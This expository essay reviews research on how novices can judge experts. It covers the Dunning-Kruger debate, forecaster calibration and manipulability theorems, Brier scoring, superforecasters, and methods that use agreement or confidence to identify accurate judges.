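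The dual burden should also matter less when people can check an answer they could not have found. Deanna Caputo and Dunning asked people to find words in grids of letters and then estimate how many they had missed. The average guess was 18, but the true figure was 154. Unlike the grammar students, these participants lowered their opinion of their own ability after seeing the full list of words. One likely reason is that anyone can see that "knife" is a word and that its letters are in the grid, whereas a student who doesn't know a grammar rule gains little from seeing a sentence that follows it.

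People can also learn enough to judge better. In another of the original studies, Kruger and Dunning gave half of 140 students about ten minutes of training in logic, which helped poor performers recognise their limitations. However, the training worked by improving their knowledge of logic, and a patient can't learn surgery before choosing a surgeon.

### The flawed evaluator

*On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) applies the reasoning from the grammar experiment to organisations. Most people who judge others' expertise have gaps in their own, a problem Dunning calls the "flawed evaluator". He argues that they therefore fail to recognise genius in others and miss superior ideas. Organisations struggle to identify their best people, and asking a large group may make this worse if too few members can identify the best idea.

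This claim goes further than the grammar experiment supports. The experiment compared poor judges with good ones, and nobody in it had to recognise a genius. The results suggest that the bottom quarter would often overlook an excellent student, but not that competent people would overlook an exceptional one. Dunning's explanation does predict that competent people would make this error, because an exceptional person will sometimes be right where a competent judge is wrong, and the judge will count those answers as mistakes.

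Complete ignorance may be less of a problem than partial knowledge. Dunning notes that very few people would offer to perform a triple bypass on a friend, while many football fans think they could manage their team better than its manager. He thinks people overclaim expertise only when they know enough to put together a plausible answer. If he is right, a patient who knows nothing about hearts may defer to a cardiologist more readily than one who has read a few articles.

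### Is the effect a statistical artefact?

Critics of Kruger and Dunning have mostly attacked their claims about self-assessment. If everyone guessed that they had beaten 65 per cent of their classmates, people who had really beaten 12 per cent would overrate themselves by 53 points, and people who had beaten 88 per cent would underrate themselves by 23. This would look just like the Dunning–Kruger effect, even though the poor performers would have no less insight than the good ones.

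In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, Krueger and Mueller (2002) argued that the real results have a similar cause. People generally rate themselves above average, and their ratings are only loosely related to their scores. Luck adds to the pattern through *regression to the mean*. Some students score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so a realistic estimate of their usual ability looks inflated next to that day's score.

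In 2006 Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman added that the pattern depends on how hard a task seems. Under their *noise-plus-bias* account, everyone's guesses about how they compare with others are noisy, and shift upwards on tasks that seem easy and downwards on tasks that seem hard. In three studies covering 12 tasks, nearly everyone gave themselves a low rank when a task seemed hard, so the poor performers looked accurate and the best performers misjudged their rank the most.

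Dunning and his colleagues replied in several ways. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) corrected exam results for luck in the scores, and Dunning reports that poor performers' overestimation hardly shrank. Dunning objects that Burson and her colleagues relied on trivia questions and a word puzzle, in which people often know that they don't know the answer. He also points out that poor performers overrate themselves even when they don't have to compare themselves with anyone. Students in the bottom quarter at a debating tournament thought they were winning nearly 60 per cent of their matches but won 22 per cent. In another experiment, offering people $100 to guess their own score exactly did not make their guesses more accurate.

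People's estimates of their own scores can still be noisy guesses around a common value. In Kruger and Dunning's first logic study, the bottom quarter thought they had answered 14.2 of 20 questions correctly and the top quarter thought 14.0, but the true figures were 9.6 and 16.9. Neither group seems to have had much idea how it had done. The grammar students had more insight, with the bottom quarter estimating 12.9 and the top quarter 16.9.

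*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested the dual burden more directly. Its 151 participants first solved 48 visual puzzles, which measured their skill, and then another 90, rating their confidence after each answer. Measuring skill on separate puzzles minimises regression to the mean. The less skilled participants again overrated their overall performance the most. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning would predict, but this did not explain why they overrated themselves. The researchers concluded that the classic effect is a statistical artefact.

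The dispute about self-assessment continues. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (2022) found the Dunning-Kruger effect in people's estimates of their own intelligence when it compared quarters of the sample, but not when it used other statistical tests that are probably more suitable. It also describes a study using newer models in which low performers on Kruger and Dunning's original tasks really were worse at judging themselves.

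In the preregistered study *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) fixed their analysis in advance and surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players with an average of almost 19 years of experience. Tournament players have public ratings based on their results, yet on average they thought they were 89 points better than their ratings. Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while top-rated players were about right. Within a year, only 11.3 per cent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed, so most of them had not simply noticed their own improvement before their ratings reflected it.

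The chess study is good evidence that accurate feedback doesn't eliminate overconfidence, but it doesn't show that weak players fail to recognise strong ones. A player who thinks his rating is 89 points too low may still know that a grandmaster is better than he is.

### What the criticisms leave standing

Regression to the mean and noise-plus-bias both concern the gap between people's opinions of themselves and their own scores. The grading experiment instead compared the grades students gave other people with those people's true scores. Luck in the original test would, if anything, have made the result harder to find, because it would have put some good students in the bottom quarter and some mediocre ones in the top, making the two groups more alike.

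McIntosh and colleagues' results support part of Kruger and Dunning's account of how people judge others. The weaker puzzle-solvers in their study had less information for telling right answers from wrong ones, and presumably would have had the same problem with someone else's answers. However, they used the information they had about as efficiently as the stronger solvers did. This suggests that weak judges mainly lack knowledge of the subject and have no separate defect in judgement.

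The grading experiment's main weakness is its small size. Its 36 participants graded five tests each on a single skill, and the difference in correlations only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Little other research supports the result. For the claim that poor performers are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, Ehrlinger and colleagues cite six studies of people judging their own answers but only two of people judging other people's, one of which is Kruger and Dunning's. It is very plausible that less knowledgeable people are worse at grading answers, but these figures are not a reliable guide to how much worse.

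### Mistaking quantity for quality

The grammar students could judge ability only from the answers. Outside the laboratory, people can use other signs, some of which are misleading.

In one experiment in *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022), 100 people played a game of making words from a board of letters and then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played the game, some with advice from a randomly chosen adviser and some without. The advice helped, but advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others. People advised by the best players still thought the advice had helped them more, although nobody had told them how well their adviser had played.

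To find out why, the researchers had two assistants rate the advice for seven properties, including how authoritative and how articulate it was. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice—They Just Give More* reports that the best players made more suggestions, and that only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was. That number had no relation to how much the advice actually helped.

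The participants preferred advice from better players without knowing who had written it, so in a sense they recognised greater ability. But they wrongly assumed that the better players' advice was more useful. A novice who relies on what Goldman calls dialectical superiority could make the same mistake. The British Psychological Society notes, however, that players with more time to absorb a long list of suggestions might have gained more from it, and the researchers don't claim that an adviser's performance is never a useful guide.

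Watching an expert can also mislead people about how far behind they are. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) found in six experiments with 2,225 participants that repeatedly watching others perform a skill can make people think they have acquired it. Someone who has watched a hundred videos of a juggler may therefore underestimate how much better the juggler is.

### Mistaking ignorance for error

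People also tend to avoid the answers of those who know nothing, when they should ignore them. On a question with two possible answers, an ignorant person who guesses will be right half the time, so a novice should neither follow the guess nor avoid it. Vaz and Mata (2022), in *Failing to ignore the ignorant*, showed 101 people difficult history questions, each with an answer from either an expert or someone completely ignorant of history. Participants agreed with the expert on about 8 questions out of 10 and with the ignorant person on 4.4, fewer than the 5 expected if they had ignored the guess.

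The bias was larger when Vaz and Mata asked other people to predict how many of ten questions about arts and culture an ignorant person would get right. The average prediction was 2.75. Someone who believed this should lower the probability they give an answer from 50 per cent to about 28 per cent when an ignorant person picks it.

Participants may have thought the questions were tricky enough to fool an ignorant person more than half the time, so Vaz and Mata ran a version in which people saw only one sample question, and compared it with guessing coin tosses. The average prediction was 4.0 correct answers out of 10 for art history and 4.6 for the coin. Chance would give 5, so nearly half of the art history shortfall also appeared with the coin, which suggests that some of it was general pessimism about guessing. The rest is still a problem for anyone with a good idea, because support from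 people known to be ignorant may make others less likely to believe the idea.

### When experts judge beginners

Greater skill may not make someone a better judge of every performance. In studies that Dunning describes, top performers overestimated how well their peers had done by an average of 26 per cent, apparently because correct answers came easily to them. Experts used to near-ideal performances might also find it hard to tell weak ones apart. If so, a conservatoire's finest violinists might be worse than ordinary violin teachers at choosing among six-year-olds.

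## Can a record of predictions separate an expert from a pretender?

Goldman's case for relying on track records is strong when a forecaster says that it will rain tomorrow, because a novice can check the claim within a day. If she instead gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, neither outcome proves her wrong, and a novice can judge her only over many days.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she forecasts with probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time. It should rain on about 70 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other probability she uses. Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* cites a 1982 theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid that makes calibration look like an excellent test. The theorem shows that a forecaster who knows and announces the true probabilities is certain to be calibrated in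 the long run, whatever process produces the weather. So the tester needs no theory of the weather and runs no risk of rejecting a real expert.

People who know very little can also be calibrated. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 per cent before each rainy day and 0 per cent before each dry one, while another says 50 per cent every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half the days when the second forecaster says 50 per cent. But the second forecaster knows only the long-run average, and her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

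### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster can pass some tests without even knowing how often it rains on average. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a tester who compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 100 per cent whenever his forecasts have been too low on average so far, 0 per cent whenever they have been too high, and 50 per cent when they have been exactly right. After 100 days, his average forecast will be within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather.

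Calibration is harder to fake because the tester checks each number separately. An opponent who controls the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise. No forecaster whose method the opponent can predict would then be calibrated. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can beat this opponent by choosing his forecasts partly at random. For any desired level of precision, some random method makes him calibrated with probability 1 on every possible sequence of rainy and dry days.

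Pomatto gives a simple version in which the forecaster says only 25 or 75 per cent. He is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on at most half of the 25 per cent days and at least half of the 75 per cent days. Suppose it has rained on 22 of the 40 days when he said 25 per cent, which is 2 too many, and on 24 of the 60 days when he said 75 per cent, which is 6 too few. He should now say 25 per cent with probability 6/8 and 75 per cent with probability 2/8, so he usually avoids the forecast that has missed by more. If only one forecast has missed, he uses the other.

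If it rains, there is a 6/8 chance that the excess of 2 grows by a half, and a 2/8 chance that the shortfall of 6 shrinks by a half. Multiplying each expected change by the size of the error it affects gives 2 × 6/8 × 1/2 = 0.75 and 6 × 2/8 × 1/2 = 0.75, so the harm and the benefit cancel. On a dry day both changes reverse direction and cancel again, so the sum of the two squared errors grows by at most 1/4 a day on average. After *T* days the typical error is at most about √*T*/2 days, or 1/(2√*T*) of all days. After 10,000 days, that is half a percentage point.

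The method fails if the opponent can see each random choice before deciding whether it rains. But real weather doesn't react to forecasts, so a forecaster who knows no meteorology could use the method.

### Sandroni's theorem

A tester might hope to solve the problem with a cleverer test than calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that this won't work for a very large class of tests. Papers on the subject usually call the tester Alice and the forecaster Bob. Alice's test can be any rule that takes Bob's forecasts and the outcomes and returns a pass or a rejection, provided that:

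- someone who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process produces the outcomes
- the test reaches a verdict in finite time.

Then for any small number δ, some random method of forecasting passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every possible sequence of outcomes. If a true expert has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing, Bob can have a 94 per cent chance knowing only the test. Such a test is called *manipulable*.

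The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and an imaginary opponent, Nature, who tries to make Bob fail by choosing the process that generates the outcomes.

1. Suppose Nature has to choose first and tell Bob its choice. Bob can announce the true probabilities, just as an expert would, and he passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. Now suppose Bob has to choose first. He commits to a random way of picking forecasts, and Nature replies with the process that is worst for him.
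3. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has to show her hand first loses, but one who only has to reveal that she will pick each option a third of the time gives nothing away. Minimax theorems extend this to many games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both can randomise, it makes essentially no difference who commits first.
4. Bob must therefore have a random strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ against every process Nature could choose.
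5. Some of these processes produce one particular sequence for certain, so the strategy works on every sequence.

Alice's test can be manipulated because of her promise to real experts. She guarantees that each process has a good answer, which also guarantees that some random mixture of answers is good enough for all processes.

Sandroni used Ky Fan's minimax theorem, which requires the set of allowed processes to be *convex* and *compact*. Convex means that any mixture of two allowed processes is also allowed. Compact roughly means that allowed processes cannot approach a limit that is not allowed. The theorem also requires Bob's chance of passing to change smoothly as the process changes. A verdict after finitely many days ensures this, because a tiny change in the probabilities then makes only a tiny difference to what Alice is likely to see.

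The theorem also assumes that Bob knows the test, and the proof doesn't tell him how to find his strategy. For some tests, though, a strategy is easy to find. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a test that Bob passes if he gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than some fixed rival forecast did. If the test lasts ten days, there are 1,024 possible sequences of rain and sun. Bob picks one at random, declares it impossible, and slightly raises the rival's probabilities for all the others. He fails only if the sequence he picked occurs, so he passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

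Waiting longer doesn't help Alice if Bob only has to announce one day's forecast at a time. Shmaya proved in 2008 that a pretender can manipulate such tests even with infinitely many days of data, as long as the rule for passing is not mathematically bizarre.

### Demanding a complete theory

Alice can do better if Bob must give her a complete theory at the start, with a probability for each day after every possible history. She can then examine his forecasts for situations that never arise. If Tuesday is dry, for example, she can still see how likely he thought rain on Wednesday would be after a wet Tuesday. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, constructed such a test that no random strategy is sure to pass. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute.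 Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed one without relying on that hypothesis.

In Pomatto's swan example, Bob announces a theory about the colours of all the swans Alice will ever see. Under any such theory, the probability that the first *n* swans are white and a black one appears later falls towards zero as *n* grows. Alice uses Bob's theory to choose an *n* for which this probability is below, say, 5 per cent. She rejects the theory only if the first black swan appears after the *n*th swan, so a true expert fails with a probability below 5 per cent. If Bob is a pretender who picks at random from a finite list of theories, he is certain to fail if the first black swan appears after the largest *n* for any theory on the list.

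Such tests are hard to use because few experts could supply a complete theory of anything interesting. They may also take a very long time to expose a pretender. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proved that under any test fair to true experts, a pretender can be almost certain of surviving for any number of periods he chooses in advance. In the swan test, a pretender who wants to survive the first million swans can announce a theory for which *n* is larger than a million.

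It is also unclear how often a pretender would fail. The sequences on which he fails form a topologically large set, but they may still be improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that whatever probabilities Alice gives to the possible futures, Bob has a strategy that, by those probabilities, will almost certainly pass the test.

### Testing forecasters against each other

Two forecasters who keep disagreeing can't both be right. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) use this to strengthen the calibration test. Suppose one forecaster often gives a 40 per cent chance that unemployment will rise when another says 30 per cent. The *cross-calibration* test examines those periods separately from the rest. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40 and 30 per cent of them, so at least one forecaster will fail if there are enough such periods.

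A true expert is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. If one takes part, a pretender is certain to fail under all but a topologically small set of processes. A stricter version of the test almost never passes two pretenders at once when everyone taking part is a pretender, but this version fails some true experts when they do take part.

Cross-calibration needs a lot of data, because Alice has to check every combination of forecasts that keeps coming up. With ten possible forecasts, there are 100 combinations for two forecasters and 100,000 for five. The forecasters must also announce their forecasts simultaneously, as in Feinberg and Stewart's model, because otherwise a pretender could copy the expert's.

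The test comes closer than the others to the novice/2-expert problem. A novice comparing two rival forecasters can see whose number was closer to the truth when they disagreed, without knowing how economies work. But if neither is a true expert, she may learn only that one of them is less bad.

### Assuming something about the process

Sandroni's theorem assumes that any process could be generating the data, but testers usually know something about the subject. Pomatto (2019) asks when such knowledge is enough to expose pretenders in finite time. He imagines a Bayesian observer who starts with a probability for each process that this knowledge allows and updates these probabilities as data arrive. A good test exists if and only if, for some choice of starting probabilities, the observer's forecasts are far from those of every allowed process. The best test then passes a forecaster only if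 she gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the observer did.

Suppose everyone knows that a coin has a fixed probability of landing heads, but only an expert knows that probability. The Bayesian observer starts by treating all values as equally likely. If 60 of 100 tosses land heads, anyone who announced a probability between about 50 and 70 per cent beats the observer. Someone who picked a number at random would have about a one in five chance of doing so. If 6,000 of 10,000 tosses land heads, only announcements between about 58.5 and 61.5 per cent beat the observer, and a guesser's chance falls to 3 per cent.

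However, Alice may reject a true expert if her assumption about the process is wrong. If the assumption is very strong, she also may not need an expert, since anyone who watches 10,000 tosses can estimate the coin's bias. Olszewski and Sandroni make this objection to restricting the possible processes too tightly.

Some plausible assumptions about a process are too weak to stop a pretender from passing. A process is *exchangeable* if the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability, as when someone draws a coin from a box of differently biased coins and then keeps tossing it. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, point out that if Alice knows only that the process is exchangeable, every finite test that is fair to experts is still manipulable. The Bayesian observer's forecasts describe an exchangeable process, so Alice can't reject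 someone for announcing them. They constructed a test that works for exchangeable processes, but it requires infinitely many observations.

### Letting the expert do research

In most of these models the expert already knows the true probabilities. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2025), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, instead assume that an expert is someone who can find out more. They start from a contract that Olszewski and Sandroni studied in 2011, in which Alice pays Bob a fee, Bob names one outcome that he says won't happen, and he pays a fine if it does. With two outcomes, an expert who knows that both are equally likely has a 50 per cent chance of paying the fine, and so does a pretender who tosses a coin. Any such contract that attracts every expert therefore also attracts pretenders.

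In Whitmeyer and Zhang's numerical example, a forecaster receives a fee of 280 but risks a fine of 600. One outcome has a probability of either one third or two thirds, and an expert can pay 20 to run an experiment that identifies the right figure three times in four. If she has no idea beforehand which figure is right, her chance of a fine without the experiment is one half, so she would lose 20 on average (280 − 300 = −20). The experiment reduces that chance to 5/12, so she earns 10 on average (280 − 250 − 20 = 10). A pretender can't run the experiment, so he loses 20 on average if he accepts the terms.

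Whitmeyer and Zhang assume that pretenders judge a contract by its worst case, so a pretender who overestimates his ability to guess the outcome would still accept. Experts must also be able to learn something useful at a reasonable cost, which seems true of many sciences, but a novice would have to know enough about the expert's research costs to set the fee and the fine.

### Scoring forecasts instead of passing or failing them

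Practical forecasting competitions usually avoid pass-or-fail tests and give each forecaster a score. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

*B* = (1/*t*) × Σ(forecast − outcome)²

Here *t* is the number of forecasts, and a lower score is better. The table compares two forecasts for a day when the true chance of rain is 60 per cent.

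| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The bolder forecaster does better if it rains, but the honest forecast has the better average score. This is true for every probability, so forecasters get their best expected score by saying what they believe. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on yes-or-no questions and gives a scale from 0 to 2.

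The Brier score is the sum of a *calibration score* and a *refinement score*. Both scores group together the days that have the same forecast. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its actual frequency of rain. The refinement score measures how evenly the groups mix rainy and dry days. A group in which it rains on a fraction *f* of the days contributes *f*(1 − *f*), weighted by its size.

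If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent has a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.25, which add up to a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who says 75 per cent before rainy days and 25 per cent before dry ones is badly calibrated, but her Brier score is only 0.0625 because she never gives a rainy day and a dry day the same forecast. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should use the Brier score because expertise lies in telling rainy days from dry ones.

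They also show that a user can correct poor calibration without any expertise. If it has rained on 40 per cent of the days for which a forecaster said 70 per cent, the user can read her next 70 per cent as 40 per cent. A user who does this from the start, using only past data, lowers her Brier score in the long run by at least her whole calibration score. But this correction can't separate rainy days from dry ones if the forecaster gave them the same probability.

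### Why tournaments survive the theorems

Sandroni's theorem doesn't guarantee that a pretender can pass if Alice turns the Brier score into a test by passing everyone who scores below 0.2. The theorem applies only if she keeps her promise to pass every true expert, and this test breaks it. If rain is as unpredictable as a fair coin, even someone who knows this and says 50 per cent every day will score 0.25 and fail.

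A tournament that ranks people by their Brier scores also lacks the same guarantee, but this seems a reasonable trade-off. An expert on an unpredictable subject may look no better than someone who always says 50 per cent, but she will still outscore people who think they have found a pattern. If there is a pattern and she knows it, no strategy guarantees a pretender an equally good score. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between 25 and 75 per cent scores 0.3125 on average whatever happens, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent.

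The theorems also concern a tester who wants to know whether the forecaster has true knowledge. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* notes that this literature does not specify how anyone benefits from finding out. Someone who hires forecasters mainly wants forecasts that lead to better decisions. If the forecasts of a person without credentials keep beating the available alternatives, the employer can use them without deciding whether she is an expert.

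The theorems are still a good reason not to accept calibration alone as proof of expertise. Scores can also create bad incentives if only the winner gets a prize, because a contestant who is unlikely to win with honest forecasts may do better by exaggerating every forecast and hoping to be lucky.

Tournaments also remove the defence that vague predictions give pundits. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the context. When the predicted event fails to happen, the pundit can also say that it almost did or still will. Calculating a Brier score requires the forecaster to give a numerical probability and a deadline.

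### How many questions does it take?

Even a fair score can reflect luck. Suppose one forecaster is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions and another on 55 per cent. A novice wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and no more than a 5 per cent risk of seeing one between equally good forecasters. If the questions are independent and each forecaster answers a separate set, the number each must answer is about

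(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. At 100 questions a year, it would take 15 years to tell these forecasters apart, though larger differences show up much sooner.

| Right answers | Questions each |
|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | about 1,530 |
| 60% and 50% | about 385 |
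| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 90% and 60% | about 30 |

Two forecasters are easier to tell apart if they answer the same questions, because only the questions they disagree on matter. If the forecasters who are right 60 and 55 per cent of the time disagree on a fifth of the questions, about 620 questions in total are enough. Asking for probabilities can also help, because it shows who was nearly sure and who was guessing.

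However, forecasting questions are often not independent. Twenty forecasts about the same war may all depend on whether one ceasefire holds, in which case they provide much less evidence of skill than twenty independent forecasts would.

Luck matters even more when a novice picks the best record out of many. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one will probably get all ten right. The novice needs to ask that person new questions to find out whether they know anything.

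### Does forecasting skill last?

The Good Judgment Project, a research programme based at the University of Pennsylvania, did this on a large scale. It competed in a tournament run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five university teams had to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts about world events. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that the questions were about events from a few weeks to several months away.

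In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's participants about 199 events. The tournament ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and from June 2012 to April 2013. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. In the first year the researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of training, and to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to work in teams of about 15.

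Mellers and colleagues found that individual forecasting skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". If success were luck, the people who did well on some questions would do no better than others on the next ones. The more accurate forecasters tended to do better on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, to be more open-minded, and to update their forecasts more often. Lasting skill had not been a safe assumption, because earlier work by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's researchers, had found that professionals forecasting political events up to five years ahead often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

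After the first year, the project also put its top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom it called *superforecasters*, into elite teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that these teams significantly outperformed all the other groups. Regression to the mean should have made the superforecasters' scores worse, but they stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*.

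Luck still affected the rankings. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If status had meant a place in the top 2 per cent and luck alone had decided it, about 2 per cent would have kept it. In the second year the best superforecaster scored 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 2, whereas giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.53.

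These results are strong evidence that past accuracy predicts future accuracy on such questions, but the superforecasters' later scores overstate their individual skill. They worked together in elite teams, and the project's randomised comparisons had shown that teamwork makes forecasters more accurate. Training also improved accuracy, by 6 to 11 per cent a year according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The consistency that Mellers and colleagues found among ordinary participants is better evidence of individual skill.

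The results also don't show that the same people could forecast events decades ahead, or that a good forecaster can design a vaccine. A tournament can only test questions whose answers will be known before it ends.

### When everyone follows the best record

Publishing track records can make them less informative, because people start to copy whoever is ahead. Huang studied this in *Track Records* by simulating scientists who try to work out which of six possible biases a coin has. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates her beliefs, but some make larger errors than others. They can all see how accurate each other's predictions have been.

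In one version, the scientists rated each other but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses. Over 100 rounds, averaged across 600 runs, the highly rated scientists were increasingly the ones with accurate beliefs. In another version, they also moved their beliefs towards those of the scientists with the best records. This made the community less accurate overall and made reputation a much worse guide to who was right.

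In the early rounds, some scientists have good records by luck. Others adopt their beliefs, including the false ones, and soon everyone believes much the same thing. Later tosses then do little to separate good scientists from bad ones, because someone who believes the chance of heads is 0.70 will predict almost as well as someone who believes it is 0.72.

Huang tried two remedies. In the first, the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, and their accuracy improved greatly once they started to share opinions. Reputation was a good guide to accuracy at first, but less so as their opinions converged. In the second, half of the scientists chose whom to listen to at random. Accuracy improved less, because they sometimes listened to people who were usually wrong.

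The results depend on how the simulated scientists learn. Huang discusses a model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman in which people slowly learn whom to consult and how many others to rely on, and the unreliable ones end up consulting the reliable ones. Real scientists can also share their data, whereas Huang's simulated scientists share only their conclusions. But her explanation is plausible wherever people see each other's scores early and can copy each other's answers. An organiser looking for the best forecasters can reduce the problem by collecting and scoring independent forecasts before anyone sees the rankings.

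## Can the best judges be found when nobody knows the right answers?

A tournament can rank forecasters because people eventually learn whether the predicted events happened. In many fields, the right answers come too late to be useful, or never come, and the only data are what each judge said. Researchers have proposed several ways to find the best judges, or the right answers, from these data alone.

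### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

The simplest method is to choose the people who agree most with everyone else. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, worked out when this succeeds for yes-or-no questions. Suppose one judge is right with probability *p* and another, independently, with probability *q*. They give the same answer when both are right, which has probability *pq*, and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Their rate of agreement is therefore

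*A* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If two judges with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ both face comparison with the same colleague, their rates of agreement differ by

*A*₁ − *A*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(2*q* − 1).

The better judge agrees with the colleague more often when *q* is above one half, because 2*q* − 1 is then positive, and less often when *q* is below one half.

| Accuracy of the others | A 90% judge agrees with them | A 60% judge agrees with them |
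|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 56% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

In the bottom row, the other judges are usually wrong, so someone who is usually right often disagrees with them and looks like the worse judge.

A novice who doesn't know whether a particular colleague is any good can average each judge's agreement with all the others. The same result then holds as long as, whichever two judges the novice compares, the other judges are right more than half the time on average.

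The derivation assumes that judges err independently and that each has answered a large number of questions. Kurvers and colleagues relaxed both assumptions by simulating ten judges who each made 10, 25 or 100 decisions and followed an opinion leader to varying degrees. Copying weakened the link between accuracy and agreement, but whenever average accuracy was above one half, the more accurate judges still tended to agree more with the others, except in the simulations with the fewest decisions and the most copying.

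They then tested the method on four sets of real decisions whose right answers had since become known. They calculated agreement without those answers, then compared it with accuracy.

| Task | Judges | Questions | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer in photographs of lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
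| Geopolitical events | 90 Good Judgment Project forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These are strong correlations for a method that needs no answer key. People who agreed with others on one set of questions also did better than average on a separate set. Twenty to 30 decisions were enough to identify the good judges. The good judges resembled one another, while the poor ones were wrong in many different ways.

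In all four tasks, though, the average judge was right well over half the time. The researchers found the relationship only among questions that most people got right, not among those that most people got wrong. A hospital that chose its radiologists this way would get good ones, but they might be no better than their colleagues at reading the scans that most radiologists misread.

People seem to reason in a similar way without instruction. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, ran six experiments in which 1,197 British participants judged informants whose competence they knew nothing about. Participants thought informants who agreed were more likely to be right and more competent. They rightly drew both conclusions less strongly when the informants were biased. In the researchers' simulations, agreement was always a better sign of a correct answer than of competent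 informants, because incompetent people sometimes guess correctly.

### Why confidence doesn't solve the problem

A novice might try to identify the people who know better by asking everyone how sure they are. Koriat (2012) tested this in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* In one study, 38 people looked at two brief displays, decided which contained an odd item, and rated their confidence. Koriat then sorted them into 19 pairs, whose members never met, and took the more confident person's answer each time. These answers were right 69.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for the more accurate member of each pair.

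In another study, Koriat showed participants pairs of irregular lines and pairs of shapes and asked them to choose the longer line or the larger shape. He deliberately included many pairs that fool most people.

| | Better member right | More confident answer right | Less confident answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
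| Shapes, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Participants were more confident when they gave the majority's answer, even though they didn't know what others had answered. Koriat argues that everyone draws on much the same clues, and that people feel sure when the clues that come to mind all favour the same answer. If most of the clues are misleading, people who happen to think of the typical ones will be wrong but more confident than those who think of unusual ones and answer correctly. Koriat's earlier research suggests that when two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

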